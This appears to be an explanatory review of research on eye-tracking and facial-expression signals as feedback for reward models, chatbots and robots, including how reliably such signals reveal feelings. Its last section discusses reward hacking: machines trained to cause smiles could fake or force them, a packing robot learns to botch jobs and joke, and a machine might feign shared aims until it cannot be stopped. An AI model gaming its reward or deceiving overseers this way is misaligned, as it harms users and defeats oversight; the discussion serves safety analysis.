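When people choose between answers, they judge each answer as a whole, so their choice doesn't show which sentence confused them. Eye movements might, because people look longer at some words than others and go back to words they didn't understand. Facial reactions might show how strongly someone liked or disliked what they saw.

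### Adding eye movements to a reward model

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, built GazeReward, a reward model that receives eye-movement measures along with the text. It works as follows:

1. A ready-made network predicts how people's eyes would move over each word of the prompt and answer. The researchers tried two such predictors. One estimates total reading time. The other estimates five measures, including the length of the first fixation and the share of readers who look at the word at all.
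2. A small trainable network turns these numbers into vectors of the same size as those the reward model uses for words.
3. The reward model receives these vectors either as a separate sequence before the text or added to the word vectors.
4. The researchers train the reward model on people's choices as usual, while the eye-movement predictor stays fixed.

They built reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training data came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and from HelpSteer2, in which annotators rated how helpful each answer was. They also tested the OpenAssistant-trained models on RewardBench, a separate benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety. The table shows how often each reward model gave the better answer the higher score, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

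| Language model | OpenAssistant, text only | With gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | With gaze | RewardBench, text only | With gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% | 46.9% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% | 50.9% | 58.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% | 41.2% | 60.5% |

The gaze columns show the best of up to six versions, which overstates the method's benefit. Averaged over all versions, the gain is 3.8 points on OpenAssistant (about 16 more correct pairs out of 416) and 5.5 points on HelpSteer2 (about 20 more out of 364). However, the researchers trained each version three times, and on both datasets every version's average beat the text-only model.

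The researchers report larger numbers because they divide each gain by the starting score. Mistral's score on RewardBench rose 19 points, from 41.2% to 60.5%, which they report as a gain of 47%. At 41.2%, the text-only model preferred the worse answer more often than the better one. The researchers attribute the weak starting scores to small models and small datasets. Gaze measures may help less when a reward model is already good.

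### Whose eyes the data came from

The predictors learned from recordings of people reading English texts, with 12 to 84 readers in each collection. These readers were not judging chatbot answers, and nobody tracked the eyes of the people who chose between answers in OpenAssistant or HelpSteer2.

A gaze predictor's output depends only on the text, which the reward model already has, so it would be the same for a reader who loved the answer and one who hated it. GazeReward therefore tests whether information about how people generally read helps a network judge text, not whether a reader's reaction reveals what they prefer.

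General knowledge about reading could still be useful, because a reward model trained on about 6,000 pairs may not learn which words people find difficult, and the predictor supplies some of that knowledge. But the gain could also come from something simpler, such as word length, which affects reading time, or from the extra trainable network. The GazeAct team tested explanations of this kind for robots by replacing real gaze with uniform and central targets. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report no similar test with shuffled reading times. They also leave training a chatbot with the improved reward model to future work.

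### Tracking people as they choose between answers

Some of the same researchers then collected the missing recordings. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people with at least a master's degree as they judged answers from OpenAssistant. For each of 30 prompts, a participant read two answers one after the other and then chose between them. The team had selected the two answers that the original volunteers ranked furthest apart.

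Participants spent slightly longer per word on answers labelled as rejected, and fixated on their words more often. The difference in reading time was 0.2 standard deviations across 326 pairs. If the differences follow a bell curve, the rejected answer took longer per word in about 58% of pairs, so a reward model that relied on reading time alone would do only a little better than guessing. Skin conductance, which rises with arousal, barely differed, averaging 3.06 microsiemens for preferred answers and 3.05 for rejected ones.

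Answer length may explain part of the difference in reading time. The preferred answers had more words, and people may skim long answers, spending less time on each word. On average, participants skipped about half the words. The preferred answers also had longer words, which take longer to read, so word length has the opposite effect.

A bigger problem is that the labels came from the original volunteers, and the participants' own choices matched them only 58% of the time. Suppose participants read an answer more slowly only when they disliked it. In the 42% of cases where they disagreed with the label, the effect would be reversed, so only 58% − 42% = 16% of it would remain in the average. The real effect would have to be about six times as large as the measured one, enough to appear in roughly nine pairs out of ten. That seems implausible, so the measured difference probably comes mostly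 from features of the texts, such as their length or clarity. An analysis based on each participant's own choices would be a better test of whether gaze reveals preference.

The team also ran the five-measure predictor from GazeReward on the same answers. It reproduced the difference in total reading time only weakly, at 0.12 standard deviations, and showed no significant difference in the number of fixations. In the 107 pairs that three people had read, the real recordings showed clearer differences, but none of the predicted differences was significant. Training a predictor on these new recordings might bring its predictions closer to the real measurements.

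### Reading time and model attention

The researchers also compared reading time with attention in language models, meaning how much weight each word receives from the other words in the answer. They ranked the words by each measure and checked how well the rankings agreed. Agreement was highest for BERT, an older type of model that processes a whole text in both directions at once, and lower for models that generate text, such as Llama. In the text-generating models, attention generally matched reading time more closely on preferred answers than on rejected ones, but some BERT models showed the opposite.

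Training on human preferences didn't make the models' attention more like human reading. The original Llama 3.1 generally matched readers better than the version trained to follow instructions, and better than a reward model built from it. The reward models matched readers more closely when given the prompt along with the answer, which is closer to what the participants saw, since they had read the prompt first.

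Part of the match may come from how the researchers calculated it. Language models split long words into several pieces, and the researchers added up the attention to all the pieces, so long words tend to get higher attention scores. People also spend more time on long words. For each model, the researchers used the layer that matched readers best, which raises the correlations further.

### Facial reactions to drawings

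The best evidence that reactions can improve a generative model comes from *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018). The study used Sketch RNN, a network that turns a list of 128 numbers into a sequence of pen strokes. Different lists give different drawings of, for example, a cat.

In a pilot with 7 people and 30 sketches, people tended to give higher ratings to sketches that made them look amused or content, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.58. They gave lower ratings to sketches that made them frown in concentration (−0.58) or look sad (−0.41). The training then had three steps:

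1. A web page showed 334 sketches to 28 people and recorded their faces through their webcams. Software estimated the strength of each expression and compared it with the person's own average.
2. A network learned to predict the facial reaction from the 128 numbers behind each sketch.
3. A second network learned to adjust a random list of numbers so that the predicted reaction improved, with more amusement and contentment and less concentration and sadness.

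The second network steers Sketch RNN, which stayed unchanged, towards drawings that people are likely to enjoy, so 63 to 69 sketches of each kind of object were enough. Cats, for instance, had larger, smiling faces and whiskers.

Jaques and colleagues tested the result on new people, who didn't know which system had made each sketch. In the first test, 76 people looked at 536 sketches. All four expressions changed in the intended direction, but only the changes in amusement and sadness were statistically significant, and neither would stay significant after a strict correction for testing four expressions.

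In the second test, 79 people compared pairs of sketches and preferred the face-trained system's 2,843 times (62%) and the original's 1,770 times (38%). This is the stronger result, because a system trained to make people smile might have produced drawings that were funny but bad. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, probably overstates the certainty, because each person made nearly 60 choices, which are not independent. The experiment also didn't compare facial reactions with ordinary ratings, so it doesn't show that facial reactions are better feedback.

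The reactions were noisy even in this simple setting. Some people smiled at the idea of a computer drawing, or at their own face on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. People also looked sadder as they saw more sketches. Averaging over many viewers evidently removed enough noise for the system to learn. People look at one sketch at a time and can take it in almost at once, but if someone frowns during a chatbot's long written answer, the system has to work out which part they disliked.

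### Reactions as context

More recent systems use facial expressions without training on them. Software detects the user's expression and adds it to the chatbot's input, so it can affect the next reply, but the model's weights stay the same.

*Empathic Prompting* (Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2025) connects commercial face-reading software to a DeepSeek model running on the researchers' own computer. Once a second, the software records the strongest emotion, how pleasant it seems and how aroused the person looks. When the user sends a message, the system adds to the prompt the most common emotion of the last three seconds and the averages of the other two readings. The researchers instruct the chatbot to respond to the words first and then adjust its tone, and to ask gently about any mismatch between words and face. In one example, a user neutrally describes a picture of poverty while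 looking sad, and the chatbot replies that it senses "a touch of melancholy".

Five people tried the system, and a language model graded the chatbot's replies for empathy, safety and how well they followed the instructions. The researchers report that the chatbot used the expression data consistently and that conversations stayed coherent, though the chatbot was sometimes wordy and made unsuitable suggestions. A test with five people can show that the system runs, but not whether it helps users.

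Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026), in *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*, ran a larger test, but with simulated students. A language model played the student and chose its facial expressions from videos of real people imitating expressions. It usually said nothing, so the tutor had to rely on the face. The researchers compared four ways of running the tutor:

- The tutor received only the text of the conversation.
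- It also received a random frame from the video.
- It also received the frame with the strongest expression, which software had selected by measuring facial action units.
- It received no image, but a short description of the action units, such as "moderately smiles".

The test covered 960 conversations, divided equally between tutors built on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five people ranked replies from a sample of the conversations, and GPT-5.1 judged all 960. With all three models, the descriptions made replies more responsive to the student's face than text alone did. The strongest frame worked better than a random one, and neither improvement made the teaching less clear. Whether the description or the strongest frame worked better depended on the model.

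The advantage over text alone is unsurprising, because the text-only tutor had no information about the face it was supposed to respond to. The comparison between frames is more useful because it shows that choosing the right moment matters. But the students weren't real and the expressions were posed, so the study can't show whether anyone would learn more. Feng and colleagues recommend testing this with real students.

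### How context differs from training

| | Reaction as context | Reaction as training data |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The next replies in the conversation | The weights of a model |
| Who is affected | The person who reacted | Everyone who later uses the model |
| Cost of a misread frown | One odd reply | A small push in the wrong direction, which builds up if the software often makes the same mistake |
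| What the system must know | How the person seems to feel | Whether the reply caused the reaction |

The last row describes the main difficulty, which also arises for a robot that learns from winces. A tutor can safely slow down for a student who is frowning at the problem, but training on that frown could penalise a good explanation.

Context can also become training data later. Stacchio and colleagues' system stores each message with the detected expression and the chatbot's reply. The researchers use these logs for evaluation, but a developer could train a reward model on similar logs by linking each reply to the expression that followed it. Users would not notice, because the camera and chat window would work as before.

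### Users without eye trackers or cameras

The recordings in these studies came from research participants or from models that simulate them. Recording a chatbot's ordinary users would be difficult, because most of them have no eye tracker and usually keep their cameras off. Reactions are easier to record with voice assistants, since the microphone is already on, and Hume AI claims to learn from its users' reactions.

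Recording gaze takes effort even with the equipment. The OASST-ETC participants repeated the calibration until the error was small and looked at a cross before each answer. Software still had to correct fixations that had drifted to the wrong line of text. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues discarded data from two of their 26 recruits. They mention a dataset of reading recorded with ordinary webcams, which could make collection simpler.

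A camera may also capture few useful expressions. In early trials, Stacchio and colleagues noticed that people often kept a neutral face while reading or typing, and that the most informative expressions appeared around when they finished writing a message. Those expressions may be reactions to what the person has just written rather than to the chatbot's last answer.

Developers could avoid some of these problems by recording a small group and then running the trained system without sensors, as the sketching study did with 28 people. The system would reflect that group's tastes, however. Recording volunteers among ordinary users would give a larger group, but people who agree to leave their cameras on may react differently from those who don't. Developers would also have to show that the reactions add something beyond ratings and choices, which people can give with a click.

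## How accurately can these signals be read, and how much do people differ?

A reaction can add information to a click only if the learner can interpret it. For faces, this depends partly on how closely facial movements follow what people feel, which psychologists have long debated.

### Do faces show what people feel?

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, evaluate the common view that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. They call an expression reliable if people usually make it when they feel the emotion, and specific if they rarely make it at other times. A robot has to infer the feeling from the face, so it needs expressions that are specific as well as reliable.

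The evidence that people reliably show emotions through the expected facial expressions is weak. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in 19% of emotional episodes, and its strength correlated at 0.32 with the measure of emotion. Both figures are better than chance, so people do sometimes scowl when they are angry, but a robot that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most of it. Specificity is largely unknown because most studies don't report how often the same expression appears without the emotion.

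In two studies of judo fighters, only 8 of 55 winners and 25 of 119 winners made a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners and which many people regard as a sign of real happiness. All eight in the first study did so while interacting with someone. Contact with an audience predicted these smiles better than the winners' own reports of how happy they were. Someone watching a robot may likewise smile because a friend has walked in.

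The meaning of a facial expression also depends on the situation. *Context Reconsidered* shows a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams, whose expression looks triumphant only to viewers who know she has just won a match. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios, but only their portrayals of fear, happiness and surprise were moderately reliable and specific.

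Other psychologists think this case is overstated. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found that the complete expected face accompanied an emotion 13% of the time, or 23% when partial expressions were counted. The correlation between the strength of the feeling and the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six classic emotions don't reliably produce their predicted faces. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data because the association is about 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. According to the reply, the analysis also left out studies of amusement and studies that compare the same person at different moments.

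The two sides largely accept the same correlation and disagree about what counts as reliable. If feelings and expressions both follow bell curves, a correlation of r means that a stronger-than-average expression goes with a stronger-than-average feeling with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

For r = 0.30, this probability is about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. That is substantial for a theory of emotion but a weak signal for a robot that has to act on one reaction. Reaching 80% would require a correlation of about 0.81. The omitted studies that compare people with themselves matter here, because a robot that has observed its user before can make the same comparison.

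In *What Basic Emotion Theory Really Says for the Twenty-First Century*, Keltner, Tracy and colleagues (2019) complain that critics concentrate on six facial expressions and ignore other evidence. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, but argue that people also express emotion through gaze, voice, touch, and head and body movements. Their argument supports recording several signals at once.

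### Smiling when frustrated

Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, asked 15 employees of a large company to recall a frustrating experience and show their frustration. About 90% did not smile. The researchers then filmed 27 students filling in a frustrating web form. The form kept rejecting their entries, included almost impossible puzzles and displayed a false claim that 94.5% of people finished within two minutes. About 90% of the students smiled while frustrated, although each was alone in the room.

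Five standard methods for automatically classifying expressions as frustrated, delighted or neutral averaged 82% accuracy on acted recordings and 42% on natural ones, where always answering "neutral" would have scored 38%.

The researchers next collected 34 clips of smiles, 20 from students struggling with the form and 14 from students watching a video of a laughing baby. Ten people watched the clips without sound. They correctly identified 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones. The best of four programs, which tracked how the strength of each smile changed over time, was right 92% of the time.

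That figure may not hold for new people or situations. The researchers tested the program on one clip at a time after training it on the others, which could include clips of the same person. The program could also use clip length, and smiles at the video lasted about 14 seconds on average, compared with 7 for smiles at the form. Some of that difference may come from the activity rather than the feeling.

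The students also differed in ways that averaging hid. Some smiled much more strongly when delighted, while one smiled in much the same way in both situations. Others began their complaint with a broad social smile and then hardly smiled again.

### Differences between cultures

Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings for *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. The recordings show people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, as they watched short videos and reported their feelings. The researchers believe that many expressions are widely shared across cultures. Cowen founded Hume AI, which sells software that interprets expressions.

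One person's reaction to a video predicted the average feeling the video produced with a correlation of 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. The average reaction of many people predicted it with correlations of 0.70 and 0.80, after a correction for the limited number of viewers. These figures are for what a typical viewer felt, which is easier to estimate than what the person on camera felt. The researchers also told participants to use their faces expressively, because some people in early trials had held back their reactions. Spontaneous reactions may therefore contain less information.

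A model trained in one country did worse in the other, mainly because people in Japan showed many feelings less intensely. Converting the intensities to z-scores within each country improved accuracy greatly. A slight smile could therefore be a strong reaction in Japan and an ordinary one in the United States. But only 61 people took part in the Japanese survey, so their individual habits could affect the comparison.

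Studies also disagree on whether people in different cultures interpret faces in the same way. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate expressions from photographs and say what each expression meant. The researchers identified 28 dimensions of expression, 21 of which had very similar meanings across the countries. By contrast, *Beyond Valence and Arousal* describes studies of indigenous populations in which people labelled faces in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Their labels matched those of other cultures only on how pleasant the feeling was and how aroused the person seemed.

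This disagreement matters less to a learning agent than to a theory of emotion. An agent often needs to know only whether a reaction is good or bad, and people seem to agree more about that. However, the frustrated students in Hoque's study smiled spontaneously, so a smile can mislead an agent even about this.

### What an agent gains by predicting reward

Cui and colleagues avoided naming emotions by training a model to predict the reward directly. If people smile when the taxi crashes, the model can learn that smiles go with crashes, whether those smiles show amusement or frustration. The game supplies the correct reward for each event, so the training doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a face means.

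This doesn't help if the same expression means different things in different situations. Detectors of conversational failure did about as well as guessing, or worse, when researchers applied them to a different task. A model also can't recover information that a face doesn't show, and most of the human judges in the Robotaxi study did little better than chance.

Opposite reactions from different people can also cancel out when their data is combined. Suppose a robot makes equal numbers of good and bad moves. Ana smiles after 80% of the bad moves and 20% of the good ones, while Ben does the reverse. Together, their smiles follow half of all good moves and half of all bad ones, so a model trained on both people will learn that smiles don't distinguish good moves from bad ones. A model trained on Ana or Ben alone could be right 80% of the time.

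### Errors in the recording

Some errors arise before any model interprets the reaction. Many of Hoque's students moved out of the camera's view, which is one reason the researchers had only 34 clips of smiles. A hand, mask or phone can hide the mouth, and thick glasses frames can cover the eyebrows. Glasses can also reflect the infrared light that many eye trackers use to find the pupil.

Small errors in eye tracking can matter when objects are close together. An error of one degree is about a centimetre on a nearby screen but 3.5 centimetres on a table two metres away, where the tracker might record a look at a cup's handle as a look at its rim. The error can also grow during a session if the glasses slip or the person shifts position.

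Software that detects facial movements needs images labelled by trained coders, and this labelling is expensive. Cowen and colleagues had 467,566 training images, but certified experts coded only 1,500 of them.

Face software also tends to work less well for groups that were rare in its training images, which may include older people and people with darker skin. Poor lighting can make this worse for people with darker skin, because the camera then picks up less contrast. The robot learns more slowly from someone if the software misses half of their brow movements. If the software mistakes their resting face for a frown, the robot may learn that they dislike everything it does.

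The participants in these experiments were not very diverse. Of Hoque's 27 students, 22 were men, and the observers in the Robotaxi study were mostly computer science students. Average accuracy in such groups doesn't show how well the system would work for a 75-year-old with glasses. Developers would need to measure missed reactions and false alarms separately for each group of users.

### Errors in the labels

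A model that predicts feelings also needs labels for what each person felt, and Barrett and colleagues argue that all the available labels depend on human judgement. Researchers may assume that a spider causes fear, observers may guess from behaviour, or participants may describe their own feelings. Physical measurements don't show which label is right, because blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry. The "accuracy" of emotion software therefore usually means its agreement with a person's label.

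The choice of labeller can affect comparisons between groups. Cowen and colleagues had raters in the United States label all the recordings, and also used software trained on the judgements of English speakers in India. If these raters missed subtle expressions on Japanese faces, that would partly explain the low correlation for individual Japanese participants.

A game score avoids this problem, but most everyday tasks don't have one. For those tasks, the robot's designers can ask people to watch a recording and rate what the robot did, a method called self-annotation.

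Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested it with 40 people and a robot photographer. The robot sometimes did unhelpful things, such as turning its camera away from the person. Each person had two sessions of three photos, with four robot actions before each photo. Participants then rated every action from 1 to 7 for photographic skill, social appropriateness and entertainment.

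Participants took about 279 seconds per session when they gave all three ratings for one action before moving to the next action, and 427 seconds when they rated every action on one quality before moving to the next quality. They also found it easier to remember what had happened when they rated after each photo rather than at the end of the session.

The researchers trained a network on 39 people's reactions and ratings and tested it on the remaining person, repeating this for all 40. Its predictions of the photographic skill ratings were off by an average of 1.16 points, significantly better than always guessing the average rating. Its predictions for social appropriateness and entertainment were not significantly better than guessing the average.

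Even the result for skill may partly reflect information other than people's reactions. The network also received the type of action the robot had just taken, and turning away from the subject is a poor move for a photographer whatever the subject's face shows. The researchers compared the network with three kinds of guessing, but not with a model that knew only the action.

### Models trained for one person

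Zhang and colleagues suspected that training a separate model for each participant would improve the predictions, but they didn't do so. Other studies support this. Training on a little of the wearer's own data raised the neckband detector's accuracy from 66% to 85%, although that test was probably too easy. The network that predicted Atari players' gaze also worked best for the person whose gaze it was trained on.

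How much a personal model helps depends on how a person differs from others. The model needs a different baseline for someone who smiles all the time, and it needs to reverse the usual meaning of a smile for someone who smiles mainly at failures. A few people hardly react at all, as in the pasta-box experiment, which leaves a personal model almost nothing to learn from.

### Why most alarms can be false

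A fairly accurate detector can still give mostly false alarms when errors are rare, as in the earlier example with gaze. Suppose a robot makes errors in 5% of moments, and a detector catches 80% of them but also raises an alarm in 10% of the other moments. Out of 1,000 moments, 50 contain an error and 950 don't. The detector catches 40 errors and raises 95 false alarms, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, are right.

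| Errors caught | False alarms in other moments | Moments with an error | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% | 5% | 34% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 81% |
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Reducing false alarms makes a large difference, while catching every error barely helps. If each moment lasts ten seconds, the first detector would interrupt the person about every 74 seconds. The last row could describe someone who shows little reaction to errors but often frowns for other reasons. The same software could therefore be useful to one member of a household and irritating to another.

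Detectors look better in tests that contain many failures than they would in normal use, where failures are rarer. As a robot improves and fails less often, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

### How many reactions are enough

A robot could wait for several reactions before it draws a conclusion. If each one independently points the right way 60% of the time, the probability that the majority is right grows slowly:

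| Number of reactions | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% |
| 7 | 71% | 97% |
| 21 | 83% | Over 99% |
| 65 | 95% | Over 99% |

At 60%, the robot needs roughly 65 reactions to be right 95% of the time. At 80%, seven are enough.

These figures require each reaction to be independent, and one person's reactions aren't. If someone habitually smiles, their smiles will point the wrong way after every error, and collecting 650 of them won't help. Milder habits also limit what the robot can learn. When N reactions have an average correlation of c with one another, they are worth roughly

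N / (1 + (N − 1) · c)

independent ones. With c = 0.1, 65 reactions are worth about 9, and the majority would be right about 73% of the time instead of 95%. However many reactions the robot collects, they will never be worth more than 10 independent ones.

Reactions from different people are closer to independent, so averaging works better across a crowd. Cowen and colleagues estimate that one American viewer's reaction captures 14.5% of the variation in expression that is relevant to the average viewer's feelings. In Japan the figure is 3.1%. If one person captures a share s, N people capture

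N · s / (1 + (N − 1) · s).

Ten American viewers would capture about 63%, and ten Japanese viewers about 24%. Reaching 90% would take about 53 people in the United States and about 280 in Japan. A company that wants to know which drawings people enjoy could practically recruit that many, but a household robot may have only one or two people to observe.

### What personal calibration costs and buys

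The easiest way to calibrate is to record someone for a few minutes and compare later reactions with that baseline, as speech software does. The system can then detect when a habitual smiler's smile weakens after a robot spills some water, rather than just detecting a smile. This requires no ratings from the person, but it doesn't show whether a weaker smile means disapproval or concentration.

To learn what a reaction means, the robot needs examples with known outcomes. Using the faster rating method, participants in the photographer study took about 23 seconds per action to give three ratings. At that rate, rating seven actions takes less than three minutes and rating 65 takes about 25 minutes. Giving one rating per action would probably be quicker.

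The robot also has to make enough mistakes. If errors occur in 5% of moments, it will take about 140 moments to collect seven errors. Researchers can speed this up by making the robot fail on purpose, as Zhang and colleagues did, but customers may not want that from a new robot.

Calibrating to each person may bring only a modest gain. Retraining the pasta-box detector on each person's reactions cut its delay by less than a second. Calibration may also need repeating, since people pay less attention to a robot as they get used to it. Candon points out that what people want from a robot can differ from person to person and even change during one interaction.

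Occasional explicit feedback could spread this effort over time. Candon's *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* proposes a model that learns from deliberate feedback and unintended reactions together. Her *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* gives the example of a robot helping someone cook who likes a clean workstation and so wants to fetch ingredients only when they need them. If the robot brings everything at once and the person frowns, it could ask whether they would rather wait. The robot can then correct its behaviour, and it also gains a labelled example of that person's frown.

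A deliberate answer is much stronger evidence than a reaction. If an answer is right 95% of the time, it multiplies the odds in favour of the correct conclusion by 19. A reaction that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5, so one answer is worth about seven independent reactions that all agree. For people whose faces barely move, the robot may have to rely only on deliberate answers.

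## What happens when an agent is trained to make people smile?

Even if software read every smile correctly, a robot trained to cause smiles could learn to cause them without doing its job. Theorists first argued about this problem in machines far more intelligent than people, but the same reasoning applies to simple robots.

### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, argued that fixed laws can't control machines much more intelligent than people, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine would look for loopholes. He wanted designers to give machines values that guide their learning. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this recogniser into more intelligent machines to reward them when people are happy and penalise them when people are unhappy. The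 machines would also learn to predict future happiness, so that they wouldn't pursue only immediate smiles.

Hibbard warned against reducing the reward to one number, such as average happiness, because that might reward a machine for letting unhappy people die. Suppose three people score 0.8, 0.8 and −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, for an average of 0.4. If the unhappy person dies and drops out of the calculation, the average rises to 0.8. In a 2006 email, Hibbard suggested counting anyone who has died as maximally unhappy, which would lower the average to 0.2 in this example.

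### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that the training would reward signs of happiness rather than happiness itself. In a 2003 exchange, he wrote that Hibbard's machine could get its reward by giving people a euphoric drug or by making huge numbers of tiny mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions, and so would connect happiness with family, food, freedom and friends. He gave himself as an example, writing that he loves to hear happiness in his wife's voice but never considers drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

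Yudkowsky later asked whether the machine would fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called this scenario contradictory because the machine would be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a real face.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would want. Suppose the training examples of "smile" are three photographs of smiling people, and the counterexamples are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. The rules "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all of these examples. A machine that learned the second rule could easily tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling person and still count both as smiles. More computing power wouldn't help, because the examples don't show which rule the designers meant. Yudkowsky added that a young machine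 can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would have the chance to correct it.

In 2004 Hibbard changed his design so that the recogniser would keep learning, with human agreement as its reward. He later argued in an email that people broadly agree about what counts as human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same categories. Yudkowsky replied that the problem would remain, because the machine could manufacture things that it classifies as agreement.

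Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* also raises an objection that holds even if the machine's idea of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work as intended. Once it is powerful enough, it could fix people's faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard (2012) came to accept a version of this, admitting in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would change people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument. His objection has some merit, since better recognition can prevent many confusions between drawings and faces, but it doesn't stop a machine from producing real smiles by the wrong means.

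### Bostrom's forced smiles

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this second problem widely known in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to an article from the IEET, a technology ethics institute, he imagined a machine whose goal was to make people smile. Its designers might expect jokes, but paralysing people's facial muscles in a smile would be more efficient. If the designers forbid direct interference with the muscles, the machine can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it can implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

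Bostrom also answered Hibbard's point about intelligence by arguing that a machine may fully understand what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they wrote. It might use that understanding to pretend to share their aims until they can no longer stop it. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* applies similar reasoning to a more recent plan for steering reinforcement learning agents, and predicts that they would cooperate only while cooperation served them.

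Critics such as Richard Loosemore reply that these stories assume a particular kind of AI, with a goal that the rest of the system's knowledge can't correct. That reply is more relevant to a future machine that might reason about its goals than to an ordinary learning robot. Training adjusts such a robot's behaviour towards whatever earns reward, whether or not it understands anything.

### A robot that jokes over a botched job

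If an agent is rewarded for a measured expression and can change that expression without doing the task well, training favours whichever approach earns more reward for less effort.

A robot packs boxes. When it does the job properly, 90% of users are satisfied. Satisfied users smile 30% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time, so 28% of users smile (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10%). If the robot instead botches the job and tells a joke, 60% of users smile, but only 30% are satisfied.

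Suppose the robot begins by joking in 5% of visits, just to explore. On average it earns smiles in about 30% of visits. The joke's advantage is therefore about +30 percentage points, while the advantage of doing the job is about −2, so each round of training makes the joke more common:

| Visits with a joke and a botched job | Users who smile | Users who are satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 90% |
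| 5% | 30% | 87% |
| 50% | 44% | 60% |
| 100% | 60% | 30% |

A developer who tracked only smiles would see steady improvement. Better packing couldn't earn enough smiles to compete, because even a robot that satisfied every user would get smiles from only 30% of them.

Checking the signal in advance wouldn't reveal the problem. While the robot does its job, 27 of every 28 smiles come from satisfied users, so a smile looks like strong evidence of satisfaction. Once the robot always jokes, at most half of the smiles can come from satisfied users, because 60% of users smile and only 30% are satisfied. The software still recognises smiles correctly, but a smile is now much weaker evidence of satisfaction than it was during the check.

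A robot that could both pack the box and tell the joke would have less reason to pack badly, but good packing would still earn little reward. It raises satisfaction by 60 percentage points, and a satisfied user is 20 points more likely to smile, so it raises the chance of a smile by about 12 points. If packing carefully takes as long as telling a second joke, and the second joke raises that chance by more than 12 points, training favours the joke.

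### Robots that learned from smiles and laughter

Joke-telling robots come closest to an agent trained to make people smile. In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to adapt a Reeti robot's choice of jokes to its audience, with laughs and smiles as the only feedback. They compared it with a version that didn't learn in a test with 24 people. Their paper *Real-Time Adaptation of a Robotic Joke Teller Based on Human Social Signals* describes how the robot could also add grimaces and sounds to its jokes.

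A robot entertainer's job is to make people laugh, so the reward nearly matches the goal. If a silly grimace gets a bigger laugh than a better joke, the robot is still doing its job by grimacing. The same reward would be much riskier for a robot with another job, because people also smile at mistakes, as many of the coffee robot's customers did. A robot rewarded for smiles soon after its actions might learn to leave out the coffee capsule, without intending to deceive anyone.

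A tutor's goal is to teach, but a child's expressions can still serve as its reward. *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that played a language game on a tablet with preschool children. Software read each child's face to estimate engagement and valence, meaning how pleasant the child's feelings seemed. The robot combined the two into a reward and used it to choose how to encourage that child. The 34 children in the two-month study learned new words.

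Valence rose significantly with the personalising robot compared with one that didn't adapt. But valence was part of the reward, so the increase shows that the training worked, not that it helped the children learn. A tutor could raise valence by praising wrong answers or avoiding difficult words. Researchers would need to compare how many words the two groups learned, and preferably how many they remembered weeks later, to rule this out.

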